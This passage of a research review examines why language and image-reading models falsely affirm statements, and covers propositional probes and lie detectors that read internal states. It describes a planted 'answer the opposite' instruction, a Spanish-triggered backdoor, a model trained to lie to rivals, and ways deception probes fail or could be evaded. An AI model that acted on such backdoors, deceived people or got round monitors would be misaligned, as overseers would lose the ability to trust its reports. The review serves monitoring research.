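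Chodavarapu gave models three options for each colour question: the correct colour, the colour of another labelled object, and an unrelated colour. When three models answered wrongly, they chose the other object's colour in 61 of 92 cases. With a plain grey image in place of the picture, they chose it in 91 of 180, which is what guessing would produce. The preference therefore seems to have come from the picture, although it was statistically significant in only one of the models. Some of the options counted as another object's colour weren't in the picture, because the test used a random colour when no other object had one on record.

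Chodavarapu warns that a model might pick a colour simply because it appears somewhere in the picture. That would be consistent with the argument here, since matching on presence predicts it. A more serious difficulty is that models also preferred the closer wrong answer on some other types of question, and part of this preference remained without the picture.

Chodavarapu's results also show that an increase in errors with more objects is weak evidence for binding failures. For each drawing of one to five coloured shapes, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered one question about a colour that was present and one about a colour that was absent. Its error rate rose from 6% with one shape to 42% with five, though neither question required binding. If binding failures explain the errors, the gap between the error rates for swapped and absent attributes should also grow as objects are added.

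The choice of absent attribute matters too. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested four language models that combine attention with a recurrent component, which carries a running summary of the text. The models read lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and had to say whether each list included a related word that was actually missing, such as "sleep". With only the recurrent component active, they wrongly said "yes" 45% to 99% of the time. Three of the four said "yes" to unrelated missing words at most 10% of the time.

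If the same thing can happen in ordinary use, a passage about a nurse might lead a model to affirm that Laura is a doctor. Comparing "nurse" with "pilot" would then exaggerate the role of binding, because "pilot" is unlike anything in the passage. A fair test needs jobs that the passage doesn't mention but that fit it as well as the swapped job does.

### A "yes" about an absent motorcycle

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens*, describe an image-reading model that was about to give a false "yes" while its activations still contained correct information. The model was asked whether a picture contained a motorcycle, but the picture showed a bus and no motorcycle. The researchers used a logit lens, which translates activations in a middle layer into words. At the position where the model answers, the activations favoured "Yes". In the same layer, the activations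 at the positions of the picture and the question translated into words that included "bus".

A picture can contain both a bus and a motorcycle, so "bus" doesn't answer the question, and the error doesn't necessarily show that the model failed to use information it had. The error also isn't misbinding, since there was no motorcycle to confuse with something else. The model may have mistaken one vehicle for another or expected motorcycles in street scenes. Hu and colleagues illustrate the pattern with this one example.

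They use "binding" in a different sense, to mean how strongly the model's next word depends on the instruction and the picture together. They measured this dependence in captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for 500 photographs. It fell as the captions went on, while the rate of invented content generally rose, but both could be effects of length. Their method for strengthening the influence of the picture and question improved two models' scores on questions about whether objects were present. This suggests that the models had been underusing the picture, but those questions don't test who or what an attribute belongs to.

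### Agents that act on the wrong person or file

An agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as email, can make a similar mistake when it acts. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026), five models handled 60 simulated office requests, such as emailing Alex about a launch. They never chose the wrong tool, but under the four methods that required them to act, they acted on the wrong person, file or event in 24% to 26% of runs. If an agent emailed the wrong Alex and then reported "I've emailed Alex", its confident statement would be about the wrong person.

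The figures fit the idea that models recognise the parts of a request more reliably than they connect them. A breakdown of the errors makes this less convincing. Under the simplest method, the published rates imply 78 wrong actions in 300 runs:

| Type of request | Wrong actions |
|---|---|
| No single right target | 25 |
| Target depends on date or version | 40 |
| Shared names, or one name in several systems | 13 |

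In the first group, the agents had no way to know the right target, and the researchers counted any action as an error. In the second, all five models chose the wrong calendar event every time, typically an internal meeting about the launch instead of the launch itself. This consistency suggests that the models all interpreted the request the same way, rather than losing track of a pairing. The agents made no errors on near-duplicate records, where interference between similar entities should be worst.

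Only the 13 errors in the last group look much like calling Laura a nurse. Even there, the task was to match a name in a request to a record that already had each person's details together.

When the agents could ask for clarification or decline, they never acted on the wrong entity, but they completed only 32% of tasks under one method and 26% under another, down from 74%. Much of the original problem therefore came from making the agents choose with too little information.

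### A general lean to "yes"

A simpler explanation is that some models say "yes" too readily, whatever the question. Chodavarapu gave LLaVA-1.5-7B statements about the positions of objects, about half of them true. The model called 74% of them true, and 98.5% when the two options were reversed. LLaVA-NeXT-7B instead chose whichever option came first about 80% of the time. Training can also bias a model toward "yes". After LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained on questions with carefully chosen wrong answers, its share of "yes" answers on a balanced test of object presence rose from 43% to 62%.

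Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates three leans that a single yes/no question mixes together: towards the word "yes", towards the option printed first, and towards affirming the statement. Ten leading models responded to 20 moral dilemmas, in some versions saying whether they approved of an action and in others whether they opposed it. Let $d_{\mathrm{yf}}$ be the lean towards "yes" when "yes" comes first, and $d_{\mathrm{nf}}$ the lean when "no" comes first. Then

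$$b_{\mathrm{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\mathrm{yf}} + d_{\mathrm{nf}}), \qquad b_{\mathrm{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\mathrm{yf}} - d_{\mathrm{nf}})$$

On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a word lean of −0.70 and a position lean of −0.21. It favoured "no", and more strongly when "no" came last. To isolate the lean towards affirming, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. With these labels, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a lean of 0.42 towards affirming, although its lean towards the word "yes" was close to zero.

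So even a recent model can lean strongly towards one answer, but that answer isn't always "yes". Moral dilemmas also have no answer in the text, so a lean can affect the model's response more than it can when a passage states Laura's job.

A lean toward "yes" and a weak binding can together cause false affirmations, which complicates the comparison between swapped and absent attributes. Suppose that, without any lean, a model gives "yes" a probability of 2% for an absent attribute ("Is Laura a pilot?") and 27% for a swapped one ("Is Laura a nurse?"). In log-odds, these are about −4 and −1. A lean that adds 2 to both raises the probabilities to about 12% and 73%. The model would then affirm most swapped pairs and few absent ones, as the binding explanation predicts, but removing the lean would correct most of its errors.

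Asking about Laura's real job as well gets round this problem. The difference

$$B = \mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{yes} \mid \text{physicist}) - \mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{yes} \mid \text{nurse})$$

does not change when a lean adds the same amount to both terms. If *B* is large and positive, the model is using the right binding, even if it says "yes" both times. Matching on presence makes *B* close to zero, and retrieving Greg's job makes it negative.

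### Familiar statements

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, made the best early case that models affirm statements familiar from their training. They gave LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B a premise and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed from the premise. Then they replaced the relation in the premise with a random one, producing premises such as "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't establish that he is a politician from Texas.

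The models were about twice as likely to say wrongly that the conclusion followed if they had separately judged it to be true. Checking only whether the names were present can't easily explain this, because the names in the conclusion also appeared in the premise whether or not the conclusion was familiar. GPT-3.5 recognised 92% of valid inferences with the original names, but as few as 55% when they were replaced with others of the same type, so the models seem to have used the names as cues for recall.

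A model can't have memorized facts about an invented Laura, but it may associate women's names with nursing. That association would bias *B* by favoring "nurse" over "physicist". Averaging *B* across the original passage and a second one, in which Laura is the nurse and Greg the physicist, would cancel the bias.

For image-reading models, the evidence that familiarity causes false affirmations is weaker. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, asked three models whether objects had colours, materials or states that they lacked. The models wrongly said "yes" to between 32% and 47% of the questions about colour. To measure familiarity, the researchers asked the same questions with a plain grey image. A model's lean towards "yes" on the grey image correlated only weakly (0.07 to 0.18) with whether it wrongly said "yes" to the real picture.

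Zhang and colleagues conclude that the visual signal drives these errors, since the same score computed with the real picture had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.84. But that score is the model's support for "yes" minus its support for "no", which determines its answer, so a strong correlation was guaranteed. The weak result for the grey image is more informative, but it did not hold for colour words, where a stronger lean towards "yes" on that image tended to go with more false affirmations.

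The study doesn't separate attributes that belonged to another object in the picture from attributes that no object had, so some of the errors could be misbinding. Others were disputes about labels. The researchers checked 20 answers that had been marked false for calling an object steel, and 18 of the objects looked metallic.

### Answering in spite of the evidence

A model might also take in the evidence correctly but answer as though it hadn't. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, looked for this by replacing pictures with black ones. They asked nine open models 1,000 questions each and counted a response as visual sycophancy if the black picture made statements such as "The image is completely black" much more probable and changed the model's predictions, but the model still gave a definite answer.

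This happened in 28.1% of the 9,000 cases. An earlier version reported 75.9%, but the researchers withdrew that figure because it wrongly included many explicit refusals. The rate ranged from 0.9% in Qwen3-VL-32B to 72% in Pixtral-12B. In two model families, larger models had higher rates. In Qwen2.5-VL, for example, the rate rose from 26% in the 7-billion-parameter version to 40% in the 72-billion-parameter version. However, the newer Qwen3-VL models almost always refused. Of the 25 responses that human judges examined, 20 gave no sign that the picture was blank.

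These cases are hard to explain as misperception, since the models detected that the picture was missing. But they are weak evidence that models say false things to please users. No user expressed an opinion, and Hong and Quan use "sycophancy" only to mean that the model gave the kind of answer a user would expect. The models also had no correct answer to suppress, because a black picture doesn't provide one. Some questions could reasonably be answered without a picture, and the cases include definite answers to those too.

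Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, hypothesize that when a model confidently answers a question about a picture it wasn't given, it either guesses from the wording of the question or forms an internal representation of the missing visual content and answers from that. Neither process requires a binding failure.

### Which false affirmations binding covers

A binding failure can explain a false "yes" when all the elements of the statement are in the input but the statement combines them wrongly. For example, the statement might assign Greg's job to Laura, say that Alice thanked Bob when Bob thanked Alice, or assert as fact something that only Laura's brother claimed.

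Binding failure doesn't explain a "yes" about a job that nobody in the passage has, a motorcycle that isn't in the image, or an object in an all-black picture, because the attribute has no other owner in the input. It also doesn't explain a false answer about general knowledge when there is no passage, since the model has to get the pairing of entity and attribute from its weights. Outdated answers aren't binding failures either, because they name an attribute that the entity once had.

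An agent asked to email Alex can make two kinds of mistake. If the request and the records together identify one Alex and the agent emails another, it has failed to connect the request with the right person. If they don't show which Alex the user meant, the agent's mistake is to email one of them without asking.

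## Propositional probes

A propositional probe reads whole statements from a model's activations. From the activations for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", it should produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). A probe that only detects "nurse" doesn't show whether the model has bound that job to the right person. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt developed propositional probes in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, released in 2024 and published at the ICLR conference in 2025. The probes use only activations from the passage, so the model never has to answer a question. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that answers falsely about a passage still represents the passage correctly.

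Li, Nye and Andreas had earlier tested whole statements one at a time, in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021). Using texts about beakers of coloured liquid, they wrote each candidate statement about a beaker as a sentence, encoded it with a language model, and compared the encoding with the activations at the tokens where the text introduced that beaker. They had to know in advance which tokens introduced each beaker.

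Feng, Russell and Steinhardt instead build statements from their parts. Their passages use 60 names, 16 countries, 14 occupations and 41 foods. Pairing each name with each country, occupation or food gives 60 × (16 + 14 + 41) = 4,260 possible statements. A separate probe for each statement would be impractical. Their method needs one direction for each of the 131 words and one measure of which words belong together.

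### Finding the words and joining them

Four domain probes look for names, countries, occupations and foods. To make the direction for "nurse", the researchers averaged the activations for "nurse" over many passages and subtracted the average for all occupations. If $u_w$ is the direction for word *w* and *Z* the activation at a token, the probe's output is

$$P(Z) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_w \; u_w \cdot Z & \text{if } \max_w u_w \cdot Z > h \\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

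The threshold *h* keeps the probe from detecting an occupation at tokens that don't name one, such as commas. The probes read layer 20 of the 40 in Tulu-2-13B, an open model based on Llama 2 and tuned to follow instructions. The researchers chose this layer after estimating how much each token and layer contributed to the model's answers. Most of the information was at the word itself, in the middle layers.

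To turn these words into statements, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the passage and save the activations at every token.
2. Use the name probe to find the tokens that hold names.
3. Use the other three probes to find the tokens that hold attributes.
4. Compute the binding similarity between each attribute and each name.
5. Join each attribute to the name with the highest similarity.

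The type of attribute determines the relation, so the method treats any country as the place where somebody lives and any food as something they like to eat. It also assigns each attribute to a person separately, so it can give both jobs to Greg and none to Laura.

### How to find the binding subspace

Computing the binding similarity requires knowing how a name's tag relates to its attribute's tag, which Feng and Steinhardt's earlier tag swaps didn't reveal. A similarity measure fitted to examples of words that belong together would capture only the variation in those examples. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt instead used the model's answers to find directions that affect binding.

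They started with passages about two people and two countries. They estimated the tag differences $\Delta_E$ and $\Delta_A$ from 200 passages, then moved both names' tags to their midpoint and did the same for the countries. With the tags erased, the model could only guess who lived where. The researchers then added a small vector *x* to one name and subtracted it from the other, and did the same to the countries with a vector *y*:

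$$Z_{E_0} \leftarrow Z_{E_0} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_E + x, \qquad Z_{E_1} \leftarrow Z_{E_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_E - x$$

$$Z_{A_0} \leftarrow Z_{A_0} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_A + y, \qquad Z_{A_1} \leftarrow Z_{A_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_A - y$$

Let $F(x, y)$ be the probability the model gives to the right country when the vectors $x$ and $y$ are added, averaged over questions about both people. With no added vectors, $F$ is about 0.5. If $x$ and $y$ point in directions that the model treats as matching, adding them restores the binding and $F$ rises.

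Changing only the names should have no effect, because nothing would distinguish the countries from each other. Changing only the countries should also have no effect, because nothing would distinguish the names. The method therefore needs a second derivative. For example, suppose that *x* and *y* are single numbers and $F = 0.5 + 0.1xy$. If either is zero, *F* stays at 0.5. If both are 1, *F* rises to 0.6, and if one is 1 and the other is −1, it falls to 0.4. At *x* = *y* = 0, both first derivatives are zero, but the mixed second derivative is 0.1.

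In the real model, this derivative is a table with 5,120 rows and columns, one for each dimension of the residual stream. A singular value decomposition splits the table into pairs of directions, ordered by how strongly they work together:

$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x, y)\big|_{x=y=0} = U S V^{\top}$$

The columns of *U* are directions for names, those of *V* are directions for attributes, and *S* holds the strengths. The researchers kept the top 50 directions in *U* as the binding subspace. The similarity between the activations at tokens *s* and *t* is

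$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^{\top}\, U_{50}\, S_{50}^2\, U_{50}^{\top}\, Z_t$$

The formula uses activations from layer 15 and applies the name directions to both tokens. The researchers believe that a name and its attribute share the same tag around that layer, and that the attribute's tag changes before the model uses it around layer 30.

To check the subspace, the researchers used passages about three people and swapped the activations of two names only within that subspace. The model then exchanged the two people's countries in its answers. This worked even for the third person, although the researchers had found the subspace using passages about two people. Swaps within random subspaces of any size failed to exchange the countries without also exchanging the names. A subspace trained directly to make such swaps succeed worked between the first and second people but not between the second and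 third.

### Greg and Laura as an example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the binding subspace has two directions instead of 50, with squared strengths of 4 and 1. Greg's coordinates in it are (1, 0) and Laura's are (−1, 1).

| Job | Coordinates | Similarity with Greg | Similarity with Laura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (1, 1) | 4 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 × 0 = 4 | 4 × 1 × (−1) + 1 × 1 × 1 = −3 |
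| Physicist | (−1, 0) | 4 × (−1) × 1 + 1 × 0 × 0 = −4 | 4 × (−1) × (−1) + 1 × 0 × 1 = 4 |

The probe assigns "nurse" to Greg and "physicist" to Laura. If the model had processed the first sentence incorrectly and given "nurse" the coordinates (−1, 1), the similarity of "nurse" would be −4 with Greg and 5 with Laura. The probe would then output that Laura is both a nurse and a physicist.

### Templates, stories and Spanish

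Each test passage gave two people a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The researchers used a template to write these six facts as plain sentences. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then turned each passage into a story and translated the story into Spanish. For comparison, the researchers asked Tulu-2-13B for the names and each person's attributes, limiting its answers to words on the lists.

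They scored both methods with the Jaccard index, the number of statements shared by the output and the true set divided by the number of distinct statements across both. If a probe swaps the two jobs and gets everything else right, four of the eight distinct statements match, so it scores 0.5. An exact match requires all six true statements and no others.

| Passages | Asking, Jaccard | Probes, Jaccard | Asking, exact matches | Probes, exact matches |
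|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 | 100% | 97% |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 93% | 55% |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 | 40% | 26% |

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt note that random guessing would score near zero, which is true of guessing from all the words on the lists. A probe that finds the right words but joins them badly scores higher. If it gives every attribute to Greg, it gets three statements right out of nine different ones, for a score of 0.33. A random subspace in place of the binding subspace also scored 0.33 on the templates, and 0.29 on the Spanish stories. The subspace trained to make swaps succeed scored only slightly higher on the templates, at 0.35. Nearly all of the rise from there to 0.99 therefore comes from the second-derivative method.

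Many errors on the harder passages come from missing a word, not from assigning it to the wrong person. On the Spanish stories, the name probe found exactly the right names 92% of the time, but the food probe found exactly the right foods only 58% of the time. If the four probes' errors were independent, all four would be right on about 68% of the English stories and 35% of the Spanish ones. The actual exact-match rates, 55% and 26%, aren't far below these figures. GPT-3.5-turbo may also have dropped or changed some facts, which would lower both methods' scores.

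The researchers trained the word directions only on templates. But they chose the thresholds using separate sets of stories and translations, so the probes were partly tuned on both kinds of text.

### When the model answers wrongly

On ordinary passages, asking the model works at least as well as probing it. Probes are more useful when the model's answers are unreliable, and Feng, Russell and Steinhardt created two such situations.

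They first put "Always answer the opposite." in front of each passage, to imitate an attack in which someone hides an instruction in text the model will read. They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish passages incorrectly. This imitates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. An English-speaking developer might not notice a backdoor triggered by Spanish text.

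| Test | Asking, Jaccard | Probes, Jaccard | Asking, exact matches | Probes, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 | 7% | 98% |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.48 | 0.90 | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.51 | 0.76 | 6% | 24% |
| Spanish stories, fine-tuned to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0% | 9% |

The instruction hardly affected the probes. This result is informative because the instruction came before the passage, so it could have changed how the model bound people to attributes. The instruction also affected the model's answers less consistently than one might expect. A score of about 0.5 corresponds to getting four of the six facts right and two wrong, so the model seems to have kept giving many correct answers. The instruction is also unclear, since "nurse" has no obvious opposite.

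Fine-tuning made virtually every answer wrong, but the probes still recovered most of the facts. Their score of 0.68 is close to 0.71, the score for getting five facts right and one wrong. However, they made at least one mistake in 91% of passages. Treating every disagreement between the probes and the model's answers as suspicious would cause many false alarms, even with an honest model reading Spanish.

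The probes also scored below the 0.78 they reached before the fine-tuning. The training may have disturbed the bindings themselves or only moved the activations away from the directions the probes read. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but the second is plausible, since Ravulapalli and Chadha saw a fixed probe lose accuracy as a model continued training.

In all of these tests, the probes decode the model's representation of the passage, not the steps that lead to an answer, so they can't establish by themselves whether a wrong answer was a misreport. They do show that misperception is a poor explanation for most of the wrong answers. The main results come from one 13-billion-parameter model, although Feng, Russell and Steinhardt found mostly similar results in Llama-2-13B-chat, a close relative.

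### Gender bias in answers and in bindings

A third test examined a bias that nobody had deliberately introduced. Each of 400 passages described two people by occupation and country, then gave the gender of the person in each country. In one, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO lives in Canada. The person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. To work out the CEO's gender, the model has to connect the CEO to Canada and Canada to "female". Half the passages gave the genders in the reverse order, so matching by order alone would not work.

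The researchers prompted the model for each occupation's gender with an unfinished sentence such as "The gender of the CEO is". For the probe, they checked whether the occupation had higher binding similarity with "male" or "female". Both methods were less accurate when the passage contradicted a stereotype, but the probe's accuracy dropped much less. Correcting for a general preference for one gender word didn't significantly change either method's accuracy.

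Feng, Russell and Steinhardt conclude that bias influences both how the model binds people to genders as it reads and how it answers afterwards. On this account, some of the wrong answers occur because the model bound a person to the wrong gender, and even a probe that read the bindings perfectly would report the wrong gender in those cases.

Dai and colleagues later ran the same test on the same model with their grid method. They trained it on texts with different people and attributes to use the activation at "female" or "male" to predict which person the word describes. They estimated the figures for the two original methods from the published charts.

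| Method | Passage fits the stereotype | Passage contradicts the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 100% | 56% |
| Binding similarity | 93% | 83% |
| Grid method | 95% | 94% |

The grid method's accuracy was almost the same in both conditions, so the right binding was available in nearly all of the passages that contradicted a stereotype. This weakens the case that bias distorted the binding. The 50 directions may instead encode some of the words' meanings, in which case "CEO" and "male" could look similar even if the model hadn't bound them. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt suspect that the subspace contains directions unrelated to binding.

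But the grid method was trained on labelled examples of correct pairings, so it is good at finding information whether or not the model uses it. The second-derivative method looks for directions that change the model's answers. The model could therefore contain a correct binding that the grid method reads, yet still rely on a biased one when it answers. Swapping the genders within each subspace and comparing how often the model's answers change would help show whether this happens.

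Dai and colleagues compared their results with the published figures but did not rerun the original probes. No one seems to have independently tried to replicate the tests with the opposite instruction or the Spanish fine-tuning.

### Word order and a third person

The binding similarity also depends partly on the order in which things appear in a text. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt tried five arrangements of two names and two countries. The probes did well on four of them, including "Alice and Bob live in France and Germany respectively." They also did well when a long description separated a name from its country.

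The exception was a type of passage that introduces Alice and Bob as friends, then gives the country where "the latter" lives before the country where "the former" lives. The probes got both countries right in 44% of these passages. Assigning each country to a random person would give 25%, and matching purely by order would give 0%, so the subspace seems to carry both the order of mention and the real pairing. In 78% of the failures, the probes assigned both countries to the same person. Requiring a different person for each country raised the score to 76%, though guessing under that rule would give 50%.

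Errors in such cases may come from the model itself. With a similar word order ("Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France"), asking the model failed almost completely, because it tended to give Alice as both the first and the second name in the text. The probes did about as well as before.

The similarity measure works less well on passages about three people, where it doesn't clearly separate the second person from the third. Swapping these two people's activations within the subspace still exchanges their countries. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt suggest that the 50 directions include irrelevant ones or miss some that matter.

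The formula could also be part of the problem. Suppose the tags lie along a single line, with values of 1, 2 and 3 in order of mention. The second person's job has the tag 2, so its similarity is 2 with the first person, 4 with the second and 6 with the third, and the probe assigns the job to the third. Multiplying positions on a line always favours one end, so the probe can never choose the middle person. Real tags vary along more than one direction, but order of mention accounts for much of the variation in several models. A measure based on the distance between tags would not have this weakness.

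### Statements the method can't express

In these passages, a country is always where someone lives. If a text said that Sean comes from one country and lives in another, the probe would output LivesIn for both. The grid that Dai and colleagues found could help because it also represents the relation. They tried 13 patterns of text in which people had different combinations of relations, such as a birthplace and a home for one person and a home and a disliked city for another. The grid directions fitted both the person's number and the relation's number well, with an R² of about 0.95. But the relation's number only gives its order in the text, so a monitor would still have to work out that, say, the second relation is "lives in".

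The method also assigns every attribute it detects to somebody. From "Laura is not a nurse" or "Her brother thinks Laura is a nurse", it would probably produce WorksAs(Laura, nurse), because the procedure has no way to represent denial or other people's opinions. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers wants researchers to recover a system's attitudes to statements, such as believing them or wanting them to be true. A propositional probe recovers only the statement. Chalmers also thinks this kind of probing will be much harder outside artificial domains, and that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade it.

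The probes also can't distinguish "Alice thanks Bob" from "Bob thanks Alice", because the lookup only joins names to attributes, and "Alice" and "Bob" are both names. Dawlah and colleagues, who describe propositional probes as the closest earlier work to their own, tested whether a monitor could find roles such as who thanks whom in the part of the residual stream that translates readily into words. When they removed that part, probes could still read the roles from the rest with 95% to 98% accuracy. Letting the probes multiply activations together, as the binding similarity does, didn't help them find roles in the removed part. A monitor would therefore have to search for the directions that carry roles, much as the second-derivative method searches for the directions that carry tags.

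Probes also have difficulty with facts that change. If the coffee starts in box A and is later moved to box B, a probe that read only the first sentence would still report box A, and one that read both sentences might report both locations.

Reading the last token before the answer would avoid this, but Tang and colleagues found that this token mostly holds the contents of the box in the question. To locate everything, a monitor would have to add a separate question about each box and read the activations again each time. Ravulapalli and colleagues also read bindings at the last token, but the information there has already been through retrieval, so a probe's result could be wrong even if the model bound everything correctly as it read.

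## Lie detectors that read internal states

A researcher can use a propositional probe to recover the facts as a model represents them, then compare them with the model's answer. In most work on lie detection, researchers skip these steps and train a linear probe on the model's activations to tell honest responses from deceptive ones. The probe gives each response a single score for how deceptive it is, whatever the response is about.

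### What the probes learn from

The training examples largely determine what such a score means. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier probes that differ mainly in their training data. Some were trained on true and false statements about simple topics, such as where cities are, and others on responses that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. Two of these training sets contained only true statements, each placed after both kinds of instruction, so a probe could learn to recognise the instruction without being trained on any false statements.

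The researchers tested the probes on Llama 3.3 70B playing 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the easier test, the false answers came after the character's prompt and the true ones after an ordinary assistant's prompt, so a probe could tell them apart just by recognising the prompt. In the harder test, both came after the character's prompt. In another test, where truth conflicted with obedience, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The probes scored "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives the AUROC for six kinds of training data.

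| Training examples | Characters, different prompts | Characters, same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True statements after "be honest" or "be dishonest" | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
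| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the last test, the five earlier probes usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful. They seem to have learned to detect whether a response follows instructions, which normally goes along with telling the truth. The new probe's training data included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, followed by either a right or a wrong answer. In these examples the truthful answer disobeyed the instruction, so the probe's perfect score on the last test is unsurprising. Its score on the characters is better evidence. Other confounders probably remain, because on Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe separated truth from obedience almost perfectly but scored 0.17 on characters with the same prompt.

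Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the assistant's usual answer as a lie, even in role-play. This is reasonable if the goal is to protect users from falsehoods, but it means a high score doesn't show an intention to deceive.

### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains how a truth probe can come out exactly backwards. In a simple game, the prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite to a rival. If a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are the same in every example, and the training data can't settle which of the two the probe reads. In conversations with rivals they are always opposites, so for any probe

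$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, a probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth at the final layer. The truth was still present and readable in the same activations, since a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on them. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and it needed labelled lies, which a developer won't have for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

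The second probe may have read a leftover copy of the bit from the prompt. When Jayabahu added the probe's direction to the activations, at most 2 in 1,000 of the model's answers to rivals became truthful. The bit was therefore available, but the model showed little sign of using this copy. The same caution applies to Laura's job, which also comes straight from the text.

### Labels depend on what the model believes

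A false answer can also be an honest mistake, and a probe trained to separate true answers from false ones may learn to detect mistakes. One precaution is to use only questions that the model can answer. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then told it to lie. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced false answers to about the rate of its ordinary mistakes. This rules out ignorance as the cause of most of the false answers, but the lies didn't mislead the people who had asked for them.

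Smith and colleagues argue that the labels are the main obstacle. Whether a false statement is strategic deception depends on what the model believes and what it wants, and researchers can't observe either. They can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety and work out its beliefs from what it does, but with a language model they have to guess at both. A model that only chats also takes few actions that they can compare with its words.

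In one example, a user asks Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help make a bioweapon, and demands a single-letter answer. A wrong letter here would count as deception under a test that counts any wrong answer to a question the model can answer. But Gemma often went on to tell the user that it was deliberately disrupting the plan, which makes little sense as an attempt to deceive.

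Smith and colleagues also consider several ways round the problem. Researchers could look for any statement that the model knows to be false, whatever its motive, but they would still need to know what it believes. They could take their labels from the model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes a plan to deceive, but the resulting detector might recognise only plans that the model writes down. They could also train a model to hold a chosen false belief, but they would then have to check that it really held it. Smith and colleagues think that nobody has good enough examples to find out whether detectors trained on simple lies will fail on strategic ones.

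*Position* (2026) reports that existing deception probes often wrongly flagged as deceptive sarcasm, translations of someone else's deceptive statement, and statements by characters who could not have known better, such as a medieval peasant.

### Do internal states show truth or recall?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes that seem to detect truth mainly detect whether the model is recalling something it learned about the subject. A model may correctly say that Barack Obama worked in Chicago, and wrongly say that he was born there, because it strongly associates Obama with Chicago. For an obscure person, it may have no such association and name a city that isn't based on anything it learned about them.

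To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classified an error as driven by an association, or "associated", if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. LLaMA-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Probes distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.58 to 0.69. The activations for associated errors overlapped heavily with those for correct answers.

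An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know*, concluded that models do not encode truthfulness at all. The later version says that internal states "mainly" reflect recall, which is easier to reconcile with the finding that probes did somewhat better than chance on the hard cases.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to facts that a prompt has just stated. The model can't recall an invented Laura's job from training, so a probe can't be detecting recall instead of truth, and the passage determines the right answer. There is also evidence that truth probes respond to what a prompt states. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed sentences such as "The children are wet" after a related premise, for example that four children were playing in water. In Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion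 parameters, the premise changed the probes' scores for the sentence that followed. Moving the model's representation of the premise along the probe's direction also affected that score. But irrelevant premises, which should have made no difference, often changed the scores too.

The objection still applies to retrieval failures. If a model looks up Laura's job and gets Greg's, it has still found a job in the passage, by much the same steps as in a correct lookup. A probe that detects only whether the answer came from the passage would score the wrong answer, "nurse", as highly as the right one, "physicist", just as a probe for recall can't distinguish Obama's birthplace from a city where he worked.

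### Different kinds of lie

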